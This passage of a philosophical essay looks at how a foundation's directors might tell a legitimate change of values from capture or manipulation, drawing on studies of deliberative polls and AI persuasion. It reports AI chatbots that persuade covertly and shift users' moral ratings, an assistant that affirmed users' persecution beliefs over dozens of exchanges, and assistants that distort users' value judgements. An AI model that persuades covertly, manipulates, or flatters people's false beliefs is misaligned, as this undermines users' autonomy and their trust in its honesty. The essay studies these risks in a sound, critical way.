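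The hidden campaign failed partly because the chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. Those who did changed their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

These results should reassure the directors about the assistant that writes their emails, but not about the debate, which would be a year of the kind of conversation that persuades people. Knowing what the other side wants may not protect them much, since participants could tell that the open chatbot was trying to persuade them and it still changed their views. The effects also go beyond survey answers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour.

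Only one of these experiments tested moral judgements. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Without revealing its aim, a chatbot argued for a stricter view if someone's rating was below the midpoint and a more lenient one if it was above. On average, low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Both changes were still present two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants had not noticed its purpose.

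The sample is small, and the chatbot may not have caused the shift. It always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the second time anyway. The neutral conversations can't rule out this explanation, because ratings in those started near the midpoint on average. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses did rule it out. Even so, a shift of half a point on a nine-point scale is a much smaller change than giving up a basic value.

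### Ideas that are hard to leave

Continued argument can correct most errors, but Forethought describes ideas so catchy that merely considering them makes a person likely to adopt them, and which then discourage any further change. It compares them to black holes. Forethought is describing mistaken beliefs about the world, but values can work the same way. For example, a movement that teaches its members that doubt is betrayal gives them a reason not to listen to anyone who might change their minds.

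Such ideas are more dangerous than ordinary mistakes because the directors cannot abandon them once they have adopted them. Suppose that in any month of argument the directors have a 1% chance of adopting a certain wrong value. If they also have a 10% chance each month of seeing through it once they hold it, then in the long run they will hold it about 9% of the time. If they can never abandon it, the chance that they hold it after ten years is 70%. Longer deliberation evens out bad luck with ordinary errors, but with this kind it keeps raising the chance that the directors end up with the wrong value.

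Sharma and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. Some users came to believe that a conspiracy was persecuting them, and they treated technical glitches and coincidences as further proof. The assistant told them they were right, sometimes over fifty or more exchanges.

A view that comes with a reason to ignore its critics is a warning sign. The sign is not conclusive, because by Fantl's argument, people who really know something also have a reason to discount counter-arguments. But if the directors ended the year with a new ranking and a new conviction that nobody outside their circle was worth hearing, they would have good reason to suspect the ranking.

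### The company people keep

Groups can change what people think without anyone giving a good reason. Sunstein found that like-minded groups polarise, which should worry the directors more when they meet alone to prepare than when they meet their critics. The evidence on discussion in general is divided. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of eighty papers, in which about half reported that deliberation increased polarisation and half that it reduced it.

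The best-controlled evidence comes from deliberative polls. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues report on America in One Room, a poll that brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend. Before it, Democrats and Republicans were extremely polarised on 26 proposals. By the end they had moved closer on 22 of them, while a control group that stayed at home changed little.

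People who move closer together may have heard good arguments, or they may just want to get along. Goyal and colleagues try to separate these explanations by asking whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom. Their measure, Kendall's τ, compares every pair of participants before and after:

τ = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that swap) / all pairs

Suppose four directors rate their support for a proposal at 2, 4, 6 and 8. If each moves halfway to the average, they end at 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5. Their disagreement has halved, but their order is unchanged, so Kendall's τ between the old and new ratings is 1. If the directors at 4 and 6 swap ratings instead, five of the six pairs keep their order and τ is 0.67, although the group is as divided as before.

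In a deliberative poll of 6,342 people in 32 countries, τ was lower among deliberators than in a control group on 97% of questions. In a second poll of 1,529 people, it was lower on 93%. The control groups, who only answered the survey twice, also consistently moved closer together, so convergence alone is weak evidence that arguments influenced people. Reshuffling is better evidence that people reconsidered, but it doesn't show that they improved, since a group that followed its most charming members would reshuffle too.

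Transcripts from a third event, with 617 students in 116 groups, give some idea of what influenced people. Groups moved towards the positions their members voiced, and more strongly when speakers justified them. New points had no comparable effect. But the measure counted examples and anecdotes as justification, so this is not clear evidence that people followed good reasons. Members who said nothing about a topic also moved with their group, though slightly less.

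Reflecting privately before a group discussion seems to affect when people's views change more than how much they change. In an experiment reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflected with an AI guide before the discussion. Their views moved 0.42 points on a seven-point scale during reflection, compared with 0.24 in a control group, and then 0.55 points during the discussion, compared with 0.70. The overall change was no different between the two groups.

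In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six AI models that had no instructions to persuade. Participants discussed topics covering 65 proposals from earlier deliberative polls, except for a control group, which discussed travel. About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said that the conversation had changed their views. Average opinion tended to move the way it had in the polls, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans did not narrow as it had in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues treat resemblance to the polls as a sign of healthy influence, but it is a weaker sign than it looks because the polls' briefing materials and the models' training data could share the same slant.

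The company people keep can also change their values slowly. This is one form of value drift, in which habit, surroundings or incentives gradually change an actor's values without the actor having weighed reasons for the change. Someone who moves to a city where the very rich live beside the very poor may be shocked for a year and then stop noticing. Forethought suggests whole societies may change like this. Industrial countries may have become more liberal because liberal societies did better economically, and many countries gave up slavery under pressure from Britain. People who have drifted usually describe the change as progress, since they judge their old values by their new ones.

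When people's values have been corrupted, they usually can't name the argument that changed their minds. Deliberation can help by making people state their reasons and notice when they have none. But a year-long debate also exposes them to social influence. If the critics are good company and the directors' old allies stop calling, the directors may gradually come to favour schools between sessions and then credit the arguments for the change.

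### Reflection that only defends

The opposite failure is that the directors deliberate for a year and correct nothing. Byrd (2022), in *Bounded Reflectivism and Epistemic Identity*, describes a woman who leaves too small a tip at lunch. When her friend looks surprised, she recalculates and adds some money. The friend then mentions a scandal in the woman's own political party, and she thinks just as hard about how to excuse it. Byrd calls an identity epistemic if it involves particular beliefs, as religious and political identities do, and he argues that people often use reflection to defend those beliefs instead of testing them.

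The evidence he collects is mixed. In two studies with more than 800 participants, people who scored higher on tests of reflection were better at recognising fake news, even when the headlines suited their party. Reflection made no detectable difference to people's tendency to believe a false statement after hearing it repeatedly. In an experiment on interpreting made-up research results, more reflective people did better on neutral topics. But on gun control, both left- and right-leaning participants were more likely to misread results that challenged their views, and this bias was stronger among the more reflective. Most of these findings are correlations between test scores and judgements, so they don't establish what happens when a particular person reflects for longer.

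Byrd thinks identity does more damage in adversarial settings than in open-minded ones. This is a risk for directors who have spent their careers as animal advocates and would be facing their ablest critics in public. They might look hard for flaws in every argument for schools and accept every argument for hens without scrutiny. If so, extra time would only help them find better excuses for keeping their existing views.

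Deliberation could also make people overconfident. If they would have kept a ranking either way, keeping it is no evidence for it, but they would probably feel that it had survived a severe test.

### From opinions to values

Most of these experiments measured opinions about policies, such as basic income, voting systems and emissions targets. Facts that changed those opinions may have changed what people expected a policy to do without changing their basic values, as happened with the empty chocolate box. Even Teng and colleagues tested judgements of particular acts, and someone can become more lenient towards a manager without changing their idea of fairness. None of the experiments measured how many people with a settled and correct ranking of what matters most gave it up after a year of argument. They therefore can't provide a figure for k, and policy opinions may well be easier to change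 than values that people have built their careers on.

They do show that persuasion can work against the truth. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation moved supporters of basic income against it by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents towards it by 0.22. If either side was right to begin with, the chatbot moved people away from the truth, and one can know this without knowing which side was right. (If the best view lies in the middle, both groups may have improved.)

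A persuader who argued equally well against right and wrong values would make c equal to k, but directors who are 80% confident need the truth to have a large advantage. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, which is evidence that argument can at least correct factual errors. But those chatbots were arguing for the truth, and nobody can instruct the foundation's critics to do the same when the question is which values are right.

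Many changes of opinion also fade. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues) found that participants in America in One Room still differed from the control group in how they voted about a year later. Their policy views may not have lasted as well. *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (PolicyEd, 2022), a teaching page about the experiment, asks students why people "ultimately went back to their old views". For most participants a temporary change does little harm. But the foundation's budget clause takes effect as soon as the debate ends, when a new conviction is strongest. Directors who returned to their old ranking six months later would find the money already gone.

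## Telling a legitimate change of values from capture

Suppose the year is over and the foundation's directors now believe schools should come before animals. They feel they have learned something important. They would probably feel the same if a skilful persuader had talked them out of a true value, so they need another way to decide whether to trust the change.

To judge whether the new ranking is better than the old one, they would have to use one of the two as the standard. Every grant that moves from hens to schools is a loss by the old ranking and a gain by the new one. Ammann points out that a change of values also changes the standard for evaluating it. Judging by the result therefore assumes an answer to the question the directors and their critics spent a year disputing.

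Ammann calls a value change legitimate if the process that produced it meets certain standards, whatever the result. The word comes from political philosophy, where people can accept a government as legitimate because of how it came to power, even if they dislike its policies. For values, the process has to respect the person's own capacity to reflect and decide, which capture does not do.

A fair process can lead to a wrong value, and a swindler might happen to push someone towards a right one. But the process still matters. If the directors' ranking is 80% likely to be right, and an influence that works equally well against right and wrong values changes it, there is only a 20% chance that the change is a correction.

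### Three ways to fall in love with jazz

Ammann's main example is Daniel, who finds jazz so dull that he sleeps through parts of a concert. But his friend loves it, and Daniel has an inkling that he is missing something valuable. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and comes to love jazz too. Elsa also comes to love it, but only after she joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members feel the same. Most people think something went wrong in Elsa's case but not in Daniel's. Since both end up loving jazz, people can't be objecting to the love of jazz itself.

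Ammann attributes the difference to self-determination. Daniel directed the process and could have slowed, changed or stopped it at any point. Elsa may have gone to her first meetings freely, but the cult then exploited her psychology in ways that left her less able to do any of these things. Agreeing freely at the start is therefore not enough, so directors are at risk if their main protection is that they signed the budget clause willingly.

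Daniel's case also suggests how someone can have a reason to acquire a value she does not yet hold. Ammann borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's idea of a proleptic reason, which is based on something whose value a person can partly sense but not yet fully appreciate. A director who suspects she has never understood why people care so much about schools has such a reason to spend time in one, before anyone has persuaded her of anything.

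Finley's case falls between these. A video app keeps recommending clips about the joys of jazz to Finley, who had no idea that jazz was worth exploring but within weeks is obsessed with it. The company makes money from viewing, and such apps can encourage compulsive use, but closing an app is much easier than leaving a cult. Ammann finds this change neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, and allows that legitimacy may come in degrees.

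Readers of her account replied with harder cases. One began with the idea that a change is illegitimate if something physically rearranges a person's brain, as heroin or an iron rod through the skull would. But antidepressants alter the brain too, and few people object to them. Perhaps they are acceptable because patients take them voluntarily. But suppose a drug that helps most people gives one patient schizophrenia. She took it voluntarily but would never have agreed to that effect. Perhaps, then, the person has to approve of the change in advance. In the reader's last example, anyone who takes a pill receives a million dollars and becomes 1% more like a mass murderer. Someone might approve of taking one, but each pill makes him more willing to take the next. If he signs a contract to stop himself, his later self may object to it, and it is no longer obvious whose self-determination counts.

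The patient's case shows that consent covers only the effects a person could reasonably have expected. It also shows that a change can be illegitimate without being capture, since nobody exploited her. The murder pills are a harder case because the person taking them approves of each pill just before he takes it. A better test is to ask someone who has not yet taken any whether he would accept the whole series. He would presumably refuse fifty pills, even if he would take one.

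Another reader argued that people might sometimes do well to accept a change they cannot stop, just as a hanging bridge may be safe to cross only if one doesn't stop in the middle. A person's present self and her idealised self might both welcome a change that gave her no chance to turn back. Ammann sees the appeal of this argument, but doubts that everyone has a single idealised self, or could know what it would accept. She admits that her criterion rules out some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button somehow secured legitimacy for each of them. She accepts this because she thinks that abandoning legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes.

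The bridge is less of a problem for her than the button. Someone who knows what a bridge is and decides to cross it has determined what happens to them, as has a patient who agrees to a general anaesthetic. The power to stop matters most to people who can't see where a process leads, and the directors will be in that position for most of the year.

### What manipulators do

A manipulator damages self-determination, but the directors also need to recognise manipulation when it happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons. He could charm her, exaggerate the dangers of her plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to withdraw his friendship, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Philosophers disagree about what these tactics have in common.

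One proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason, as in the popular picture of subliminal advertising, where a message makes people buy a drink without thinking about it. But none of Irving's tactics completely bypasses Tonya's reasoning, since she can weigh the guilt or the threat and then give in. Some influences may also bypass reason without being manipulative, such as graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, an example from *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021). A more careful version defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people do not notice and could not easily notice. That covers many cases, but people usually notice nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure.

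The most influential account, according to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that he thinks she shouldn't. Irving does this if he makes Tonya more frightened of her plan than he thinks the dangers justify. But emotional blackmail need not involve a trick, because Tonya may be right to fear losing him. The account also makes manipulation depend on the influencer's own standards. A critic who believes that everyone should feel crushing guilt about children without schools would not be tricking the directors by making them feel it, even if the guilt left them unable to think.

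If manipulation is a kind of pressure, then Irving manipulates Tonya by making her worse off if she refuses. This explains the emotional blackmail but not lies and exaggeration, which may do her no harm if she ignores them.

Others look at who gains. Kenton and colleagues call an AI system's message manipulative only if the person's response benefits the system. This separates manipulation that the system's objective rewards from ordinary mistakes, and engineers can often check what the objective is. They admit that the condition isn't standard for human manipulators, whose benefits are harder to identify. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a surgeon who picks the wording that will steer a patient towards the best treatment. There is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die. The surgeon may gain nothing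 from this choice of wording, yet many people would still call it manipulation.

Each account identifies some real tactics and misses others, so the directors would do better to look for all these tactics than to choose one definition. Kenton and colleagues take a similar approach. Besides the benefit, their definition requires only that the message bypassed the person's deliberation, gave her a faulty mental state or put her under pressure. They concede that this also covers jokes and stories with plot twists. Such false alarms do little harm if the directors respond by looking again, but could do a lot if they automatically reject the change.

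### Moral learning in conversations with an AI

Sharma and colleagues made a similar distinction in their study of real conversations with Claude. They call a value judgement distorted if it is not true to the person's own values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It could distort her value judgement by pressuring her, without her noticing, into putting economic needs above a forest that matters to her.

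To avoid counting every change of mind as damage, they told the language model that classified the conversations to require two conditions. The user must have taken on a value from the assistant, and must later have regretted or disowned it because of the assistant's influence. The instructions exclude people who reflected on a new view and made it their own, who found words for a value they already held, or who adjusted a value after learning they had a fact wrong. Signs of genuine learning include pushing back, feeling clarity or relief, and saying "I've decided" instead of "you convinced me". A reluctant "I guess you're right" is a bad sign if the user later feels talked into it.

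The conversations came from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed plainly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, which left about 110,000 of the 1.5 million. A larger model then rated how far each user was handing over moral judgement, from "none" to "severe". In a check on 350 ratings, the larger model agreed exactly with a human 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The small model wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations that the larger one would have rated moderate or severe for some kind of distortion, so the counts are probably a little low.

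The larger model rated 7,883 conversations, about one in 190, as moderate or severe for value judgements. *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of the study, gives a rate of roughly one in 2,100 for severe cases. For distorted beliefs, Anthropic gives a severe rate of about one in 1,300. Users nearly always asked for the moral verdict themselves, with questions like "am I wrong?", and rarely argued with the answer. The assistant most often judged someone's character, for instance by calling a partner toxic.

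These ratings measure the opportunity for distortion, so someone who asks an assistant whether she was wrong may just be collecting another opinion. Sharma and colleagues found no users expressing regret over a value, but in about one conversation in 5,500, a user expressed regret over an action, such as sending a message the assistant had drafted. This may be because a partner's angry reply can arrive within minutes, whereas people may take years to realise they have adopted someone else's values.

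Their conditions also fail to detect successful capture, because a person who has been completely won over has no regrets. Elsa would sincerely say "I've decided". A director who had listened to a good argument might well say "you convinced me", and that should not count against her.

Testing an adviser is easier than testing the person it advises, because nobody has to know whether that person has lost her own values. For *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) invented users with very odd values, such as caring about palindromes, who had to choose between that value and something conventional like money. They scored 25 language models partly on whether the models respected the odd value or steered the user towards the conventional option. Anthropic's models supported users' agency best overall but did worst on this measure. However, an adviser that respected every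 odd value without question would never help anyone correct one.

### Questions an advocate can ask

The directors can look for all these kinds of influence by asking themselves six questions about any value that has changed:

1. Can I state the reason?
2. Would it still move me from another speaker, in another order or after a delay?
3. Did whoever influenced me profit from the change?
4. Could I have said no?
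5. Can I go back?
6. Would my earlier self accept the process?

If a director says that schooling improves every later decade of a child's life, her opponents can examine that reason, but they have nothing to check if she can only say that schools feel more important now. People are good at inventing reasons after changing their minds, so a reason is more convincing if it has some weight with someone who missed the debate. Some legitimate changes are hard to put into words, though. Daniel may never be able to explain what he hears in jazz, but he can tell a friend which records to play. A director who changed her mind in a classroom can likewise ask a sceptical colleague to visit the same classroom.

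The surgeon's two sentences contain the same information, so a patient whose choice depends on which one she hears is responding to something besides the odds. The directors can check for this by asking someone who dislikes the new conclusion to write out the argument for it, reading the objections first, and rereading everything a month later. Who is speaking should still matter when the evidence is testimony, since a vet's opinion about a hen's pain should count for more than a fundraiser's. Waiting detects only influences that fade, and the changes in moral ratings that Teng and colleagues reported persisted after two weeks.

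People who profit from changing someone's values have a reason to use any argument that persuades, whether or not it is true. One of Ammann's readers suggested that leaders stir up nationalism for their own purposes, and that employers may have taught people to value professional success more than the money or the work itself would justify. But teachers are also paid for teaching true things, and people can manipulate without gaining, as in the surgeon's case. If someone does profit from the change, the directors should look harder at their other answers. They should also ask who profits on their own side, because staff who work on animal campaigns profit if the ranking stays as it is.

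The directors can work out whether they could have said no by looking at what would have happened if they had. The consequences could range from something minor, like an awkward dinner, to something serious, like losing most of their friends. They should consider the consequences at every stage, since Elsa could have skipped her first meeting much more easily than her fiftieth.

Nobody can unlearn an argument at will, so saying that a change of values is reversible has to mean that good reasons could still restore the old value. This depends on whether the directors still talk to people who would offer such reasons, and still think those people worth hearing.

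The question about the earlier self resembles the one Briggs's agnostic faced about her university. The directors should describe the process accurately, leave out where it led, and ask whether they would have agreed to it a year ago. The description has to cover the whole process because of cases like the murder pills. But the earlier self may have bad reasons for refusing. Someone brought up to despise a neighbouring people might refuse to eat with them, even though sharing a meal is a fair way to learn that they are decent. Her refusal should count if she can say how the process would damage her judgement, but not if she only dislikes where it might lead.

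### A corrected fact

Suppose the directors ranked fish far below hens because they believed that fish feel no pain, and a critic shows them good evidence that fish do. Their priorities will change, whether or not their basic values do. Even before the change, they would have wanted to know about this evidence. They can state the reason for the change, and anyone else could have given it to them. Even if the critic runs a fish charity, they can check the evidence without his help, and better evidence could change their minds again.

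The main danger is selection, because even accurate information might be manipulative if someone chooses it to produce an effect. The Encyclopedia makes this point about nutrition labels, which may lead people to choose food for health instead of taste. A critic who described only the studies that found pain could mislead the directors without saying anything false. So when the directors ask another speaker for the argument, they should let that person choose the facts too.

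### A year in a close-knit community

Suppose one director takes a year's leave and lives in a village that runs its own school. She teaches reading, eats with her neighbours every evening, and comes home believing that children matter more than hens.

She can state part of the reason, because she saw what children gain when they learn to read. A colleague who hears that reason but wasn't at the dinners may be less moved. The village gained a teacher. She was free to leave, but leaving became harder as she made more friends. She might have agreed to the year in advance, though perhaps not if she had known how rarely she would talk to anyone who disagreed with her neighbours. Her case is closest to Finley's.

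The reader with the murder pills thought that such change is usually fine. People take on the values of any group they join, he wrote, at first as a kind of mask, and then the mask becomes part of them. He also objected that real cults are bad at keeping their members, which suggests that Elsa's situation is unusual. But people can be free to leave a group, and their judgment of it can still be poor while they are in it. And although all company influences people, deliberately using it to convert them is different. The Encyclopedia makes a similar point about a crowded subway car. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Villagers who had invited the director because their warm dinners convert visitors would be acting rather like him.

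She can keep some of what she took from the year and reject the rest. After a few months among her old colleagues and some people from neither group, she may find that what she learned about reading still seems important and that she can explain it to the board. If she also came home feeling, as her neighbours do, that people like her colleagues who care about hens are cold, that feeling may have faded.

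### An argument against many values at once

*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses arguments that challenge values by explaining where they came from. It compares them to the case of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that she was given a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief might still be true, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it. The premises of evolutionary debunking arguments are that natural selection shaped people's values and that it does not track moral truth. The conclusion is that those values are unjustified. Some of these arguments target particular values, such as retribution or the preference for one's own species, while others target morality as a whole.

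A critic might tell the directors that their sympathy for hens is a side effect of an instinct to protect helpless infants. This argument does well on all six questions. The directors can state it, and they could have read it in any philosophy journal. Nobody pressured them, they can still listen to replies, and their earlier selves had no objection to reading philosophy. If the argument changes their minds, nobody has captured them. They still have to decide how much it should change their views.

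The discovery about the pill removes the support for one belief without supporting another. Likewise, the critic has given the directors less reason to put hens first, but no reason to put schools first. He needs a separate argument for that, and affection for children is at least as likely to have an evolutionary explanation. If he extends the argument to all values, the directors also lose the moral judgement they would have used to choose a replacement. Dale and Saad raise this problem for engineers choosing values for an AI system. They suggest that when an argument counts against a very large part of what people believe, rejecting the argument may be more reasonable than overhauling the beliefs.

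The argument's force also depends on what makes values right. If moral facts depend on people's attitudes, as the philosopher Sharon Street concludes from her own debunking argument, then an evolutionary history no more discredits values than a social history discredits rules of etiquette.

Dale and Saad add that a debunking argument can affect how confident people should be even if it is unsound. Suppose the directors think there is a 25% chance that the critic's argument works. If it works, they should be only 50% confident in their ranking, and if it fails, they should remain 80% confident. Their confidence should therefore fall from 80% to 72.5% (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.725). So the directors can regard the process as entirely legitimate and still keep their ranking.

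### What an imperfect test is worth

Nobody has measured how well these questions separate corrections from corruptions. Suppose that, used together, they lead the directors to reject 80% of corruptions and, wrongly, 10% of corrections. In the model's original example, the chance of a correction was 6% and the chance of a corruption was 4%. After the test, the chances of accepting each are

0.06 × 0.9 = 0.054 and 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008

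With the test, a change that the directors accept has about a 0.87 chance (0.054 / 0.062) of being a correction, up from 0.60. If they go back to their old ranking whenever they reject a new one, they have an 84.6% chance of finishing the year with the right ranking, compared with 82% without the test.

The test helps even more if the debate is riskier. With k at 0.1, the chance of corruption is 8%, and without the test the directors would do better to skip the debate. With the test, they would accept only a fifth of those corruptions, so the chance of accepting one would be 1.6%, compared with the same 5.4% chance of accepting a correction. The debate would then be worth having, as long as gains and losses are equally large.

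Making the test stricter can make the directors less likely to be right. Suppose a stricter version rejects 95% of corruptions but also half of all corrections. With k back at 0.05, about 94% of the changes that pass are corrections, but the directors' overall chance of being right falls to 82.8% because they reject so many good changes. This fits Ammann's view that preventing people from making legitimate changes to their values is also a harm.

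A trial debate on factual questions could give the directors rough estimates of c and k and also show how often their test goes wrong. Suppose they debate 400 questions and change 60 answers, 30 for the better and 30 for the worse. Before seeing the correct answers, they apply the test's six questions to each change. If they reject 24 of the bad changes and 3 of the good ones, the test rejects 80% of bad changes and 10% of good ones, as assumed. When they use it on values, it will catch few corruptions that come from honest but misleading arguments, since nothing is wrong with the process in those cases. It can therefore catch 80% of corruptions only if most of them involve capture or drift.

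### When the judge has changed too

The directors would answer the questions with minds that the year may have changed. Elsa might say that she can explain why jazz is wonderful, that the cult's leaders gained nothing, and that she could have left whenever she liked. Some tactics directly damage a person's ability to judge, as when Irving makes Tonya doubt herself so that she will rely on him.

Suppose half of all corruptions also distort the directors' answers so badly that the test misses them all, while it still catches 80% of the others. The test then catches only 40% of all corruptions. The chance of accepting a corruption rises to 0.024, and the chance that an accepted change is a correction falls from 87% to about 69%. A second test to check the first would not help much if the same people applied it.

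Many of the questions are about facts that an outsider can check, such as who paid the critics, which studies they left out, and whether colleagues who asked awkward questions stopped getting invitations. Elsa may sincerely believe that she was free to leave, but someone else can check whether the door was locked. This is another reason to judge the process, because outsiders who rank hens and schools quite differently can often agree about what happened. It is harder for an outsider to tell whether the directors' earlier selves would have accepted the process.

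Outsiders have been influenced too. If the same persuader has reached two judges, they may agree for bad reasons, so the directors should look for people who have different friends, sources of information and interests. Ammann accepts that nobody can judge values from outside all influence, because everyone is part of a long history of value change. She thinks there is no reliable recipe for noticing one's own blind spots, and hopes only for processes that sometimes push people past the limits of their surroundings.

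The directors' old values are part of that history too. One director may have come to put animals first in her early twenties, while working her first job under a charismatic founder and among colleagues who all agreed. If that process would fail the six questions, her earlier self is not a neutral judge of the new ranking, and going back to the old one is not automatically safe. She also has less reason to be 80% confident that the old ranking is right, so she has more to gain from a debate whose process she can trust.

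## Setting the terms of the commitment in advance

Under the budget clause, the money goes elsewhere if the critics prevail. The clause doesn't specify who decides whether they have prevailed, what counts as prevailing fairly, or how soon the money goes. The directors can settle these questions before the debate begins, while they still hold their present values and nobody knows who will win.

### How open to be

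Gloor's essay, *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, describes a spectrum of ways to reflect, from conservative to open-minded. A conservative reasoner guards some of her opinions against change, which turns them into convictions. At the conservative extreme, she has made up her mind about everything and gains nothing from further thought. An open-minded reasoner tries to learn as much as she can without favouring any view, and puts off forming convictions. The same person can be conservative on some subjects and open-minded on others. She might be sure that she wants to live partly for other people but undecided about whether it is good to create new happy people.

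Gloor thinks both extremes are a mistake for nearly everyone. Intelligent and otherwise decent people have often failed to notice moral catastrophes going on around them, and unless moral philosophy has already reached its ceiling, someone who closes her mind completely will probably miss something similar. (He adds that the progress since then looks less impressive beside Jeremy Bentham, who already held many of today's views on slavery and women's rights in the late eighteenth century.)

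Someone who stays completely open never reaches an answer. The point of reflecting is to arrive at some values, so even a very open strategy has to become more conservative towards its end. If there are moral facts, she should settle each question once she knows enough to see the answer. If there are none, Gloor doubts that any moment is obviously right for settling it. She also can't wait until she feels ready, because she may never feel ready unless she gets into the habit of forming her own views. The debate therefore needs an end date that doesn't depend on how sure the directors feel. London and Mohseni's stopping rule could help them choose one if they can estimate what another month of debate would add.

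Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, said he could think of only one way to keep a moral opinion safe from later arguments, which was to block the arguments out, and he called this a "dangerous hack". Gloor replied that he means something milder by a conviction, namely an opinion that its holder is very confident she won't change and would hate to lose through a process she doesn't endorse. He wouldn't mind much if he joined a community where beetroot was cool and peer pressure taught him to like it, but he would mind if his moral convictions changed that way.

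People will occasionally lose convictions of this kind, but if they lose them often, they were overconfident. The directors can check this by keeping count. If they list twenty opinions and are 95% sure of keeping each one, they should expect to lose about one. If they lose five, either they were too quick to call their opinions convictions or the debate is affecting them in ways they didn't foresee.

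Gloor also separates good reasons for forming convictions early from bad ones. Two bad reasons are the beliefs that a rational person must have an answer to everything and that, without moral facts, nobody can be wrong about her values. One good reason is that a person can't help being convinced and understands the alternatives well. She might show this by passing an ideological Turing test, in which she states her opponents' view so well that they take her for one of them. Another good reason is that she doubts she could protect her views from unwanted drift, and they matter too much to risk. Directors who fear a year of charming critics could use this second reason to defend almost any conviction, so they should also have to pass the test.

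### What to protect

Suppose the directors protect a few convictions, such as that cruelty for amusement is wrong and that pain matters whoever feels it. If one of these is mistaken, the debate can't correct it or anything that follows from it, which may be a lot. Protecting even a harmless-sounding conviction like "pain matters whoever feels it" rules out in advance part of a critic's case that pain matters more in creatures with plans for the future.

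With c at 0.3 and k at 0.05, as before, and equal stakes, protecting a value is worthwhile if it is more than about 86% likely to be right. The directors' 80% confidence in their ranking is below that threshold, but their confidence that cruelty for amusement is wrong is presumably well above it. However, overconfident directors would protect opinions that they should leave open to revision.

They could instead protect only seemingly neutral rules of debate, such as equal time for both sides and access to all the evidence. But Gloor doubts that a completely neutral procedure exists, since even an AI adviser built to be impartial has to use some philosophical method. For example, a rule that only written arguments count would exclude whatever a director learned by spending a week in a classroom, and a rule that every intuition needs a principle behind it would favour people with tidy theories.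 If the directors can't change such a rule, they will keep making the errors it causes, because any objection to the rule must also follow it.

If the directors protect nothing from change, some errors can become hard to correct. In the second month, a persuasive critic might convince them that they have heard enough from animal advocates and can stop inviting them. Any mistake the directors made after that would be hard to undo. They would do better to protect two or three convictions from being voted down, though not from being discussed, and to allow changes to the rules only slowly and with an outsider's agreement.

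### The conditions of the debate

Anyone who reflects has to choose how to do it, and many of these choices affect the result. One is the order of the arguments. Gloor asks readers to imagine someone who becomes more attached to her principles each time they fit everything she has heard so far, which gives an advantage to whatever she hears first. If the directors begin with a month on how much suffering a dollar can prevent, they may come to judge schools by how much suffering they prevent. If the directors begin with what a child can become, they may go on to ask what a hen can become. Wording also affects the result, and no adviser can avoid choosing some words over others.

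He also lists pitfalls, most of them for a person who reflects for a very long time with the help of advanced technology. She might ask for a simulation to learn about kinds of pleasure and emerge centuries later having forgotten her ideals. Attackers might simulate her surroundings to work out how to influence her conclusions. He imagines, with the Narnia stories in mind, a sweet so delicious that people would give up all their other values to eat more of it, which might feel to them like being convinced by a moral argument. She might also find the process so strange that she picks some values on impulse to be done with it.

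After eleven months of meetings, some of the foundation's directors may be tired enough to vote for whatever ends the meetings. Pleasure may also sway them, even though they don't face centuries of it in a simulation. For example, they may enjoy hearing grateful parents make speeches at the opening of a school, and they would get no such thanks from hens.

One proposal from AI alignment research is to separate deliberation from competition. People deliberate when they think about what they want, learn from one another and work out their disagreements. They compete when they make money, run political campaigns, buy advertisements or fight wars. Competition rewards beliefs that help people win, so rivals who compete for long enough may end up with values that neither would have chosen. They could agree to stop competing until they finish deliberating, but they would also have to halt any economic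 development that might give one side an advantage. The proposal would let them keep competing through AI systems that earn money for them and keep them safe, while they deliberate at their own pace. Without such systems, people can separate deliberation from competition only to a limited extent.

The budget clause does the opposite, because it gives the critics a financial reason to win the argument. A critic who runs a schools charity could multiply its income by being persuasive. The directors can remove most of this incentive by paying critics a fixed fee and barring their organisations from receiving any of the redirected money. They can also promise their own staff that nobody will lose a job in the first two years whatever the result, since staff who fear for their jobs also have a reason to try to win.

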